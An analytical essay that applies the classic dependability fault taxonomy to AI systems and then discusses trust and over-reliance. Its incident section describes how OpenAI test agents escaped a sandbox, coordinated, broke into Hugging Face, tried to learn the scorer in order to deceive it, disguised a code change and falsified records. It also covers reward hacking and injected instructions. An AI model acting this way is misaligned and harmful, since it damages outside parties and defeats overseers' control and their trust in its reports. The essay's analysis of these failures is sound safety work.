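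A badly chosen objective closely fits the description of a bad decision. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to earn high ratings from its users, and the chatbot learns to praise hopeless business plans. The developers chose ratings on purpose, probably because they are cheap to collect, and saw the fault only when users started to lose money. But it is hard to say whether the choice was an accident or incompetence. Investigators of a bridge collapse can compare the engineer's work with what a competent engineer would have done. There may be no such standard for training objectives. In its technical report on a break-in by its own agents in July 2026, OpenAI writes that *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended, occurs in all current frontier language models. If every leading developer has the problem, the fault reflects the limits of the field's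 knowledge, and the taxonomy has no category for that.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which people use a model and those in its training data. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists two forms of it, together with wrong labels, as problems of training data quality. In *covariate shift* the inputs change, as when people use a pedestrian detector in snow after training it in a warm country. In *concept drift* the correct answer changes for the same input. For example, a sudden series of small foreign payments may once have suggested a stolen card but later become normal because people subscribe to foreign websites.

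If the car is supposed to drive in winter, snow is an ordinary input that the detector ought to handle, and the fault is that the developers left snow out of the training images. Avižienis and colleagues mention a similar omission, in which a specification describes the conditions of use incompletely. Although no human made the snow, it doesn't fit the taxonomy's class of natural external faults, because natural faults there damage or disturb hardware and the camera works well in snow.

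Concept drift is harder to classify. When the developers trained the fraud detector, their data was accurate and complete, and the detector was right. The bank's staff may have been at fault for not retraining it, but only if they could have noticed the drift in time. The taxonomy has a class for hardware that was sound and then wore out, but no equivalent class for a learned model that gets worse because the world has changed while its parameters have stayed the same.

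An *injected instruction* is text that an attacker plants where an AI agent will read it, such as on a web page, hoping the agent will follow it as if its user had written it. The taxonomy handles this well in one respect, because it already covers "exploits", programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. Avižienis and colleagues classify the use of an exploit as an operational, external, human-made, malicious software fault, and an injected instruction works like an exploit written in ordinary language. Wang and colleagues treat injected instructions as a matter of integrity, which by their definition requires that injected content gain no authority over an agent's actions.

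The vulnerability inside the agent differs from the typical one in the 2004 paper, which is a programmer's mistake, such as a missing check on the length of an input. An agent follows instructions in text because its developers trained it to do so, so this weakness is closer to the vulnerabilities that developers deliberately accept for cost or convenience. The objective viewpoint also separates events that are otherwise alike. Suppose someone writes a page of installation advice telling human readers to delete the old version first, and an agent that was only supposed to summarise the page deletes the program. The writer meant no harm, so the fault is nonmalicious, but the agent's weakness and the remedy are the same as they would be if the instruction were malicious.

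Many companies build products on a model that another company trained. The taxonomy already covers this situation in its discussion of off-the-shelf components, which may contain unknown faults and come with incomplete or incorrect specifications. It also uses the term *reconfiguration fault* for a wrong setting that someone introduces while changing a system in use, for example by installing a new software version. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) describes a modern example, in which an update to the underlying model or its settings can disrupt previously stable behaviour.

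### When nobody has stated the function

The taxonomy defines errors and faults in terms of failure, so people who cannot agree whether an output is a failure also cannot agree whether there is an error or fault to look for.

Whether an output is a failure depends on the system's function, or what people intend it to do. The developer of a pedestrian detector can state its function in one sentence, even if the details need more work. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot, because users decide what to do with the model after its release. Suppose someone describes a lump to a chatbot on a hospital's website and asks whether it is cancer. The user wants an honest estimate. The model's developer wants it to give general information and recommend a doctor, and the hospital wants it to answer only questions about appointments. Any reply goes against what at least one of them intended,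 and the 2004 paper does not say whose intention counts.

Avižienis and colleagues do allow that failures can be "subjective and disputable" and may take judgement to identify. This helps when people agree on the system's function but overlooked a case. If an agent told to tidy a company's files deletes the company's accounts, people will agree that it failed even though no document prohibited the deletion. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same allowance by counting a departure from "explicitly specified or implicitly expected" behaviour as a failure.

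Judgement helps less when people disagree about the function itself. The hospital and the patient could agree on every fact about the chatbot's reply and still disagree about whether the reply was a failure. If two assessors who disagree in this way read the same 1,000 replies, and one counts 20 failures while the other counts 80, the failure rate is either 2 or 8 per cent, and more testing will not show which figure is right.

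Judgement may also come too late to prevent a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby note that fault tolerance depends on well-defined requirements, because without them engineers cannot recognise when a system has entered an error state. A program that checks an agent's actions has to decide within a fraction of a second whether to block a payment, before the customer and the bank can settle what they expected.

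Using another vocabulary does not remove the difficulty. Khlaaf notes that "fault", "error" and "failure" have no consistent meanings across standards, and uses the definitions in a 2017 standard for systems and software engineering. In that standard, an error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. The annotator's slip is an error under that standard but a fault in the 2004 paper, so readers need to know which vocabulary an incident report uses. The standard defines failure as an inability to perform a required function, or to perform within specified limits, so somebody still has to state the function and the limits.

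Wang and colleagues avoid the need for a general specification by writing one for each task. It has four parts, S = (G, I, A, B):

- G is the outcome that the task requires.
- I is the set of *invariants*, conditions that must hold throughout.
- A is the set of actions that the agent may take.
- B is its budget of time, money or other resources.

Suppose an agent has to move customer records to a new database. G might be that every record is in the new database, and I might be that no record changes during the move. A might be that the agent may read the old database and write to the new one, and B might be that it finishes within an hour. The agent completes the task if G holds at the end. The specification can also describe a safe way to stop without completing the task, such as asking a person for help.

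This makes many failures easy to identify. An agent that copies every record but also e-mails the customers has gone outside A, regardless of what language models are for. The method suits tests, where researchers write the tasks, but in ordinary use people seldom state the invariants. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight to Rome will not think to add that it should leave her Paris hotel booking alone.

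### Recent classifications of faults in AI systems

Several works from 2025 and 2026 adapt the older vocabulary to AI, and they tend to sort faults by component or symptom. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) is closest to the 2004 paper. It applies the standard terms to an agent's calls to outside tools, such as a calendar or a database. A tool can fail in its timing, by answering late or never, or in its content, by returning a wrong or unusable answer. The failure may be permanent, transient or intermittent (coming and going in bursts). The terms fit easily here because a tool usually has a specification. The study also excludes attacks and faults inside the model, which fit the taxonomy least well.

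*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* covers a wider range of failures by adapting *failure mode and effects analysis*, an engineering method that lists how each part of a system can fail and the causes, warning signs and remedies. It considers failures arising from data, models, tools, operating conditions, organisations, attackers and governance, and, for agents, from planning and action. The model failures it lists include hallucination and *miscalibration*, a mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It also counts unclear rules about whom to alert as a failure, because they affect whether anyone notices and contains a technical failure.

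*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) classifies faults from real agent systems, along with their symptoms and root causes, along four dimensions that correspond to the components of an agent. It also looks for faults, symptoms and causes that regularly occur together, and checks the result in a study with 145 developers. Separating a fault from its root cause returns to the question of how far back to look for causes, which the 2004 taxonomy leaves to the investigator.

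A classification by component is more useful to a developer deciding where to start fixing a broken agent. The 2004 viewpoints are more useful for deciding what to defend against, since they distinguish accidents from attacks. Neither has an obvious place for an agent that is as persistent, inventive and good at finding weaknesses as an engineer would hope, but uses these abilities against a company unrelated to its task.

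### The break-in at Hugging Face

This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran the agents without some of the safeguards it uses in its products, in a *sandbox*, an environment that should have kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI, the agents got out through flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software. They then used login credentials that other people had left exposed online, and weaknesses in the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers. Between 11 and 13 July, they gained control of parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and obtained credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private collections of code.

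METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, examined the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been unable to contact one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

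Neither OpenAI nor METR classifies these events by the 2004 taxonomy. Applying it requires choosing a system boundary first. If the system is Hugging Face, the incident was a security failure. The agents read private code, which breached confidentiality, and ran their own programs on its servers, which breached integrity. The agents' actions were an external fault, and the vulnerabilities that let those actions succeed were internal faults.

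If the system is taken to be OpenAI's whole test, including the agents, the sandbox and the monitoring, then it failed too. Its function was to measure the models' abilities without affecting anyone outside. Its failure reached Hugging Face as an external fault, so the two failures belong to a single chain. Few people would dispute that the test failed, even though the models are general-purpose. METR reports that each agent was instructed to use only one particular weakness in a target program, which is a statement of authorised actions like the one Wang and colleagues recommend.

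OpenAI's system contained several kinds of human-made fault:

- Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. METR notes that the developers of the test had not intended this, so it was a mistake.
- Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to re-create a program without seeing it gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. The developers chose the reward on purpose but overlooked the loophole, so the fault was partly a decision and partly a mistake. OpenAI adds that the boundary is hard to draw, because a clever shortcut is sometimes what developers want.
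- OpenAI switched off safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities. This was deliberate, and it is the kind of trade-off that Avižienis and colleagues describe. Whether it was a fault depends on whether the sandbox should have been enough.
- Staff did not stop an earlier run. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to the same test but advised that the run could continue. As Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. In the taxonomy, this was a bad decision or an omission during operation.

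OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. No independent party has established whether the signals were missed by accident or through incompetence. The terms of METR's investigation excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own inquiry.

### Was the attack malicious?

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish malicious from nonmalicious faults by people's objectives, either the developer's or those of "the humans interacting with the system". Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted to harm Hugging Face, so by this definition the attack was a nonmalicious fault.

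The same paper also lists *intruders* among the things a system may encounter, and defines them as malicious entities ("humans and other systems") that try to exceed their authority to alter or halt a service or reach confidential information. Apart from the word "malicious", this definition fits the agents. In 2004 the two passages were easy to reconcile, because the paper's only example of a nonhuman intruder is malicious software, and a virus serves the objective of the person who wrote it. No person had that objective when the agents at OpenAI broke in, so the break-in looks like an attack under the definition of intruders but an accident under the other definition.

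One possible solution is to look at the agents' own objectives. METR used AI to analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It found that 97 showed an interest in the *scorer*, the program that marked the test, and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR concludes that the agents mostly attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions.

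These figures are rough. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did much of its analysis, had taken part in the attack. In about 7 per cent of the records, agents had falsified some of the actions shown, though METR saw only small-scale tests of this. Still, according to both accounts, the aim was to pass the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the incident said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

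A fault may count as malicious even without any wish to do damage, because the 2004 paper describes malice in two ways. In one passage the objective is to cause harm to the system. In another it is to alter how the system functions, and the possible goals include access to confidential information. If a student breaks into a school's computer to learn how the examiners will mark his paper, but has no wish to hurt the school, his break-in is malicious only under the second description. The agents' apparent motive was almost the same as the student's. If an agent's objectives count at all, METR's finding therefore rules out malice only in the first, narrower sense.

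METR describes one episode as "straightforwardly malicious and deceptive". An agent with stolen credentials proposed a change to a private code repository at Hugging Face and gave it a harmless-sounding description. METR's judgement is based on what the agent did and how it disguised its action, and would hold whatever the agent hoped to gain.

One nonmalicious class almost fits. Avižienis and colleagues describe operators who act deliberately to overcome an unforeseen situation, or who break a procedure without realising what damage may follow. An impossible task is an unforeseen situation, and the agents broke the rules of the test. But they cannot all have been unaware of the possible damage. METR found that agents often described the attack in their reasoning as outside their task and sometimes raised ethical doubts, which seldom changed what they did. One agent avoided interfering with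 Hugging Face's running machines because of the risk, but went on using the stolen credentials.

In practice, Hugging Face should treat the attack as malicious. The agents searched for weaknesses, shared what they found and tried again when something blocked them, so failure rates from random testing would have been no more useful against them than against human attackers. If the company classed the incident as an accidental error, like a typing mistake, it would prepare for the wrong thing. OpenAI, however, should investigate the attack as a non-malicious fault, because investigators looking for a person with a bad motive would find nobody and might overlook the impossible tasks and the rewards in training.

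So "malicious" has covered both whether the source of a fault adapts to get past defences and whether a person wanted the harm. For burglars and viruses, the two answers were nearly always the same. For AI agents, an investigator has to check each separately, but the 2004 taxonomy has only one viewpoint for both.

OpenAI has reached a similar position from experience, writing that agents' behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety and security incidents. It is now preparing rules that require staff to raise an alarm when agents try to get round a boundary or coordinate without permission. Staff can apply these rules without first deciding what the agents, or anyone else, intended.

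## What is trust, and how can it be misplaced?

The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues defines trust as "accepted dependence", so trust is an attitude of whoever relies on a system, whether or not the system deserves it. In this sense, OpenAI trusted the sandbox that should have kept its agents off the internet.

### Accepted dependence

System A depends on system B to the extent that B's dependability affects A's. Dependence ranges from total, where any failure of B makes A fail, to none, where B cannot make A fail. A heart monitor without a battery depends totally on the mains supply, but one with a battery that lasts an hour depends on it less, because it fails only in longer power cuts. Computer scientists had already used "depends upon" as a yes-or-no relation, in which A cannot deliver correct service unless B does, but Avižienis and colleagues made dependence a matter of degree.

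If B is not dependable enough for A's purposes, engineers can improve B, make A less dependent on it, or add ways of tolerating its failures. If they do none of these, they have accepted the dependence. They may accept it explicitly, for example in a contract with the power company. People can also accept dependence without thinking, as when a visitor steps into the hospital's lift, or unwillingly, as when a town has only one power company.

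Avižienis and colleagues propose measuring A's trust in B by how little A has done to tolerate B's failures. By this measure, a hospital with no generator trusts the power company more than a hospital that has one, whatever its managers say. But if the managers are worried about power cuts and cannot afford a generator, the measure reflects the hospital's exposure to power cuts rather than its managers' confidence in the power company.

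### A reviewer who stops checking

Dependence can grow without any change in the system that people depend on. Imagine a hospital where a model sorts emergency patients by urgency and makes a mistake in 2 per cent of cases. A nurse reviews every case and catches 90 per cent of the mistakes, so the share that gets through is

2% × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2%

After some quiet months the nurse grows complacent and catches only 30 per cent:

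2% × (1 − 0.3) = 1.4%

Among 10,000 patients, the model makes 200 mistakes in both periods. The number that gets past the nurse rises from 20 to 140.

A simple measure of the hospital's dependence on the model is the share of the model's mistakes that get through, which rises from 0.1 to 0.7. If an update doubled the model's error rate, an attentive nurse would let through an extra 20 mistakes per 10,000 patients, and a complacent one an extra 140. If the nurse stayed complacent, the hospital would need a model that errs in fewer than 0.3 per cent of cases to return to the original rate of 0.2 per cent.

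Nobody at the hospital decided to trust the model more. The written procedure still requires a review of every case, so an assessor who reads only the procedure would conclude that the hospital tolerates most of the model's mistakes. Testing the model again would not reveal the problem either, because its error rate is still 2 per cent.

### "Trusted" as a security term

Security engineers call a component *trusted* if its failure can break the security policy. The program that checks passwords is trusted in this sense, because if it accepts a wrong password, an intruder can read patients' records. The term describes the component's position in the design, not its reliability. A trusted component may be full of faults, so security engineers try to have as few trusted components as possible and examine those few thoroughly.

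A component can therefore be trusted without being trustworthy, and the reverse:

| | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted** | A password checker that engineers have examined thoroughly | An e-mail agent that can read confidential files and send messages to anyone, and that obeys instructions planted in its inbox |
| **Not trusted** | An accurate calculator whose results a clerk always works out again by hand | A chatbot that invents facts, but sees only public documents and writes drafts for an editor to check |

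The e-mail agent is dangerous, while the calculator only wastes the clerk's time. The company can make the agent trustworthy, which requires a better agent, or stop trusting it, which requires only a change of permissions. An agent that can't send messages outside the company can't leak files that way, even if it still obeys planted instructions.

Bloomfield and Rushby take the second approach, aiming to "minimize trust" in AI components by surrounding them with guards. How much a guard reduces the need for trust depends on the claim. For example, navigation software that confines a drone to a permitted area removes the need to trust the learned model to stay there, but not the need to trust it to deliver a parcel.

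*Zero trust* is a network security policy that presumes no participant in a network to be trustworthy, as Tidjon and Khomh (2022) explain in *Never trust, always verify*. Users inside and outside the organisation must prove their identity and permissions, and the checks continue for as long as they have access. The server that carries out the checks is still a trusted component in the security engineer's sense, since it could let anyone in if it failed.

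### Attitude and behaviour

Psychologists usually mean something different by trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as the attitude that an agent, such as a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Reliance* is the behaviour that may result. People's beliefs about a machine shape their trust in it, which shapes their intention to rely on it, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow.

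A nurse may distrust the triage model but still approve its decisions because 50 patients are waiting. Lee and See would call this reliance without trust, whereas Avižienis and colleagues would call it unwilling trust. To find out how much it depends on the model, the hospital needs a record of what she checks and corrects, because a questionnaire about trust would measure only her attitude.

Lee and See describe trust as well *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust can lead to *misuse*, in which people rely on a machine inappropriately. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust can lead to *disuse*, in which people reject useful help. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers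 and lost much of their potential benefit.

Trust can be right on average but badly distributed. Lee and See use *resolution* for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Say that a fifth of the hospital's 10,000 patients are children, and that the model errs on 6 per cent of children and 1 per cent of adults. It then makes 120 mistakes on children and 80 on adults, which is still 2 per cent overall. A nurse with time to check only a fifth of the cases would find about 40 mistakes by choosing patients at random, but one who knew that the model was worse on children could check all the children instead and find 120.

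### Trust in a contract

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, give an extreme example of this idea. They imagine a model that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation shows users which kinds of case it gets right, they can trust it on those. On this view, users need to be able to anticipate when the model will be right, which they cannot do from a good average alone.

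"Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence" concludes that people who talk about trusting an AI model should state what they trust it to do. The paper calls this the *contract*, though it need not be a formal agreement. For example, the contract might be that the model diagnoses pneumonia correctly in adults, or that it does not discriminate by race. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of upholding it. A person trusts the model with respect to that contract if she believes the model can uphold it and accepts being vulnerable to what the model does.

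The definition requires vulnerability. Someone who already knows the answer to a question loses nothing if the model gets it wrong. Jacovi and colleagues therefore argue that experiments that ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measure neither trust nor trustworthiness.

They call trust *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. If users trust a model because its screens look professional, their trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if somebody secretly made the model worse. This suggests testing whether trust is warranted by measuring users' trust, changing how well the model works, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust follows the change, the more of it was warranted.

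Jacovi and colleagues note that other writers call warranted trust "calibrated", but trust can be calibrated without being warranted. Suppose a nurse expects the model to be right 98 per cent of the time because its display impresses her, and by luck she is correct. Her trust is calibrated because it matches the model's accuracy, but unwarranted because it is based on the display. This does no harm until an update makes the model worse without changing the display.

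Warranted trust can come from two sources. *Intrinsic* trust arises when people understand how a model reaches its decisions and find that it reasons as they think it should. *Extrinsic* trust comes from the model's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues write that extrinsic trust in an AI model is essentially trust in its evaluation. This trust is justified only as far as the test cases resemble the cases that users will bring.

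### Friends and services

*AI and Trust* (Schneier, 2025) distinguishes *interpersonal trust*, which rests on morals and reputation, from *social trust*, which rests on laws and security technologies that make strangers' behaviour predictable. To send a package across town, you can rely on interpersonal trust by asking a friend whose character you know, or on social trust by paying the post office, whose staff you have never met. Social trust is less intimate, but it works on a much larger scale, such as that of a global delivery company.

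Schneier thinks people often confuse the two, especially with companies, and will do so even more with AI. A chatbot talks like a friend, so its users will tend to treat it as one. But when it recommends a hotel, they cannot tell whether it chose the hotel because it suits them best or because the hotel paid the chatbot's owner. Schneier calls such services "double agents". He also notes that people sometimes have to trust a powerful institution, such as the local police, because they have no alternative, and that they will often be in the same position with AI. This is the unwilling trust described in the 2004 taxonomy.

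Schneier proposes regulating the people and companies that control AI systems. Laws cannot deter a chatbot, but large enough penalties can make it unprofitable for its owner to build one that secretly puts the owner's interests ahead of the user's. Schneier also says that the market will not provide social trust by itself. That may be too strong, since he credits Uber's star ratings with making drivers and passengers behave. But ratings work less well when customers cannot see that anything went wrong, and a traveller seldom learns that a chatbot failed to mention a better hotel.

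### Is contractual trust a matter of dependability?

Bloomfield and Rushby adopt Schneier's distinction and consider interpersonal trust inappropriate for AI. They then try to bring social trust within dependability engineering:

1. Social trust rests on rules and constraints, such as those that govern a postal service. If these rules count as a contract, social trust is contractual trust.
2. A failure to uphold the contract counts as a hazard.
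3. The vulnerability that Jacovi and colleagues require means that such failures cost the trusting person something.
4. To show that a system is trustworthy with respect to its contract is then to assure its dependability, with the contract as its requirements.

The argument works well for a system with a narrow purpose. The contract for a car's emergency brakes would limit collisions and needless stops, and an engineer can collect evidence about both. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the argument is harder to apply to general-purpose models, which lack clear contracts. They consider using the "constitution" of Anthropic's model Claude, a list of principles that includes respect for privacy, as a contract. They would want an independent guard to enforce these principles, but doubt that anyone could build one. For example, a request to rewrite an essay could come from someone writing in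 a foreign language or from a plagiarist, and the guard may be unable to distinguish the two.

The four steps connect *trustworthiness* with dependability, but Bloomfield and Rushby go on to describe contractual *trust* as an issue of dependability assurance, which does not follow. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that contractual trust is a belief, which may have nothing to do with how trustworthy the system is. Nurses could ignore a hospital's triage model despite excellent evidence that it is dependable, or obey it when the hospital has no such evidence.

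Bloomfield and Rushby could answer that they are interested in the trust people ought to have. Assurance is the process of making belief in a claim rational, so it would establish how much people should trust a system even if some of them ignore the result. The argument succeeds with that amendment, but finding out how people actually behave would then require separate evidence.

Others who accept the idea of a contract disagree about what evidence would show that a system upholds it. *Trust in AI* (2022) scores a model's contractual trustworthiness by a person's subjective estimate of how likely the model is to succeed, based on its observed behaviour. According to its subtitle, interaction with the model as a black box is both necessary and sufficient for trust. Such interaction may be sufficient for film recommendations, but for rare and catastrophic failures the claim conflicts with Littlewood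 and Strigini's calculations, which show how little confidence a feasible number of observations can provide.

Social trust also includes an expectation of accountability, which a failure rate does not measure. Someone who sends a valuable parcel expects the post office to answer for it if it disappears. If two delivery services lost equally few parcels but only one paid compensation, most people would have more reason to trust that one.

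### Trusting a machine or only relying on it

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI at all. People who rely on an alarm clock do not feel betrayed if it fails to ring, though they might if a friend broke a promise to wake them. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) objects on these grounds to the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had recommended a relationship of trust with AI.

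Ryan's *In AI We Trust* examines three accounts of trust. The *affective* account requires the trusted party to have emotions, and the *normative* account requires that it can be held responsible. Ryan argues that AI systems meet neither condition. They do meet the conditions of the *rational* account, but Ryan considers what it describes to be a form of reliance, not trust. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* similarly argues that medical AI can be reliable but not trustworthy. *Keep Trusting* quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, who called the idea behind "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense".

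Much of this dispute is about words. An engineer who says that a braking system trusts its camera means that the system has no other way to detect a pedestrian, not that the camera has feelings or duties. Ryan could accept every such statement if it said "relies on" instead of "trusts". Jacovi and colleagues come close to making this substitution. They speak of trust only when users attribute humanlike intent to a system, and accept "reliance" as a name for trust in other automation. By their usage, one person could trust a program that another only relies on.

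Ryan's worry about responsibility matters in practice. If a hospital says that its triage model "betrayed our trust", the phrase draws attention away from the managers who bought the model and the developers who trained it. Schneier shares this concern, although he is willing to speak of trustworthy AI. He insists that, at least in the near future, a human is always responsible for what an AI system does.

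The affective account has difficulty explaining why people trust the post office, which has no emotions. The normative account can explain this, because a court can hold an institution responsible. By the same reasoning, someone could properly trust the company that runs an AI service and merely rely on the model. This distinction preserves most of what both sides want, provided that some company is in fact held responsible for the model's mistakes.

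### Experiments on over-reliance

Whatever philosophers call it, people do act on the advice of AI systems, and experimenters can measure how they go wrong. Following advice often is no sign of over-reliance, because the advice may be good. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) therefore divides decisions according to whether the AI was right:

| | The person follows the AI | The person overrides the AI |
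|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct adherence | Detrimental overriding |
| **AI is wrong** | Detrimental adherence | Corrective overriding |

Accepting the model's mistakes and overruling its correct decisions both matter. The attentive nurse misses only 20 of the model's 200 mistakes, but if she also overrules 1 per cent of its 9,800 correct decisions, she adds 98 mistakes of her own. The total is 118, not much better than the 140 left by a complacent colleague who never overrules a correct decision.

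*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data using suggestions they were told came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The first result suggests that some over-reliance has little to do with belief, since a person may suspect that a suggestion is wrong and still leave it because that is easier. An employer could address this by making corrections quicker.

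*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) measured how much people depended on AI advice in a decision with no single right answer. In the study, 400 employed South Korean adults with workplace pension plans each chose an investment portfolio, received either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from an AI model, and could then revise their choice. The two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37 per cent as much as the recommendations did. For example, if one recommendation had put 80 per cent of the money into shares and the other 40 per cent, the two groups' final allocations to shares would have differed by about 15 percentage points.

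This figure resembles the share of the triage model's mistakes that get past the nurse, since both measure how much a change in the AI's output affects the final result. The participants combined the advice with their own judgement instead of accepting or rejecting it. The advice changed how much risk they took but didn't make their portfolios more efficient for that level of risk. Two leading AI models also gave substantively different recommendations given the same information, so a saver's exposure to the stock market could depend partly on which model the pension provider had chosen.

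The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues that has the most dramatic figures. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

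| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were wrong in most cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. The review warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated. The AI was also wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, after making no errors in the early ones, which gave readers reason to trust it.

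Laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem in other ways. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task like their own work. But lack of incentive cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task.

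A trial with real patients found no sign that doctors copied what a chatbot had written. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not, and a classifier could hardly distinguish them. The study calls this compelling evidence against direct adoption of the chatbot's content. But copying would leave little trace if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have written themselves, and the result does not show that they would have caught a serious mistake.

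Disuse may be just as harmful in medicine. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a signal of over-reliance in its simulation. But it also cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. One possible reason is that the doctors overrode correct suggestions.

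A hospital cannot tell from these results how well its own nurse is checking, but it can find out by adapting the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose. It could mix 100 invented patients into the queue, each with a wrong urgency rating, and count how many the nurse corrects. To find out whether she also overrules good decisions, it would have to add invented patients whom the model has rated correctly. The hospital would need to repeat the test, since a nurse who catches 90 of the 100 errors in January may catch only 30 by the summer.

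## What does "trustworthy" mean to dependability engineers and in AI standards?

*Trustworthiness* is the quality of deserving trust. Dependability engineers treat it as nearly a synonym of dependability. AI policy documents use the word for a longer list of qualities, which usually includes fairness and transparency. A model that screens job applicants can therefore be trustworthy in the engineers' sense but not meet a policy document's requirements.

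### Four names for one goal

By 2004, dependability was competing with three other concepts, *survivability*, *high confidence* and *trustworthiness*. Survivability went back to American military standards of the late 1960s, where it meant that a system could resist a hostile environment and still fulfil its mission. High confidence was an American federal research programme's term for systems whose behaviour has well-understood and predictable consequences. Avižienis and colleagues compared the four concepts and found them "essentially equivalent in their goals". Elsewhere in the paper, they complained about the "unnecessarily confusing introduction of purportedly 'new' concepts".

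The earlier report by Avižienis and colleagues compares three of the concepts, leaving out "high confidence". It defines survivability as the capability to fulfil a mission in a timely manner, and trustworthiness as assurance that a system will perform as expected. Both definitions come with lists of threats, such as attacks, accidents and operators' mistakes. The definitions of dependability don't specify threats, so an engineer can claim, for example, dependability with respect to design faults only.

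Calling these definitions "essentially equivalent" slightly overstates their similarity. Suppose a delivery drone brings every parcel on time but occasionally drops a piece of its casing into the street. It fulfils its mission, but people on the pavement have no reason to trust it. The definition of survivability also doesn't require grounds for confidence, as the definitions that use "assurance" and "justifiably" do. Still, all these definitions measure a system against a standard that somebody has to set, whether that is a mission, an expectation or an acceptable rate of failure.

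### The definition in *Trust in Cyberspace*

The definition of trustworthiness in that comparison came from the National Research Council's *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Security Agency had requested the study. The United States was coming to depend on computer networks for transport, finance and energy, although experts had known for some time that these networks were not trustworthy.

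*Trust in Cyberspace* gives two definitions of trustworthiness, as transcribed in InterPARES Trust's terminology database (entry *Schneider 1999*). On page 2, a networked system is trustworthy if it does what is required despite disruptions in its environment, mistakes by users and operators, and hostile attacks, and if it "does not do other things". On page 316, trustworthiness is the assurance that a system deserves to be trusted because it will perform as expected despite such threats and despite errors in its design and implementation.

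The difference resembles the one between the two definitions of dependability. Suppose a town takes over a traffic-light controller from a bankrupt supplier, with no documents or test records, and the controller happens to have no faults. It is trustworthy by the definition on page 2 because it does what is required, but not by the one on page 316, because nobody has any assurance that it will keep working.

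Avižienis and colleagues remarked that the definition of trustworthiness did not explicitly list internal faults. The full wording weakens this point, since both passages mention design and implementation errors. The main omission is hardware that wears out.

The National Research Council's study named correctness, security, reliability, safety and survivability as examples of the dimensions of trustworthiness. It therefore treated survivability as one part of trustworthiness, whereas the 2004 paper treated the two as equivalent. The study also warned that a system made of trustworthy components need not be trustworthy, as the earlier example of the train doors illustrates.

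### How the list grew

The meaning of "trustworthy" had begun to broaden before anyone applied the word to AI. Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) recounts that Bill Gates sent Microsoft staff a memo on "Trustworthy Computing" in January 2002. A company white paper named four pillars: security, privacy, reliability and business integrity. Business integrity concerns the seller's conduct, which testing the software could not establish.

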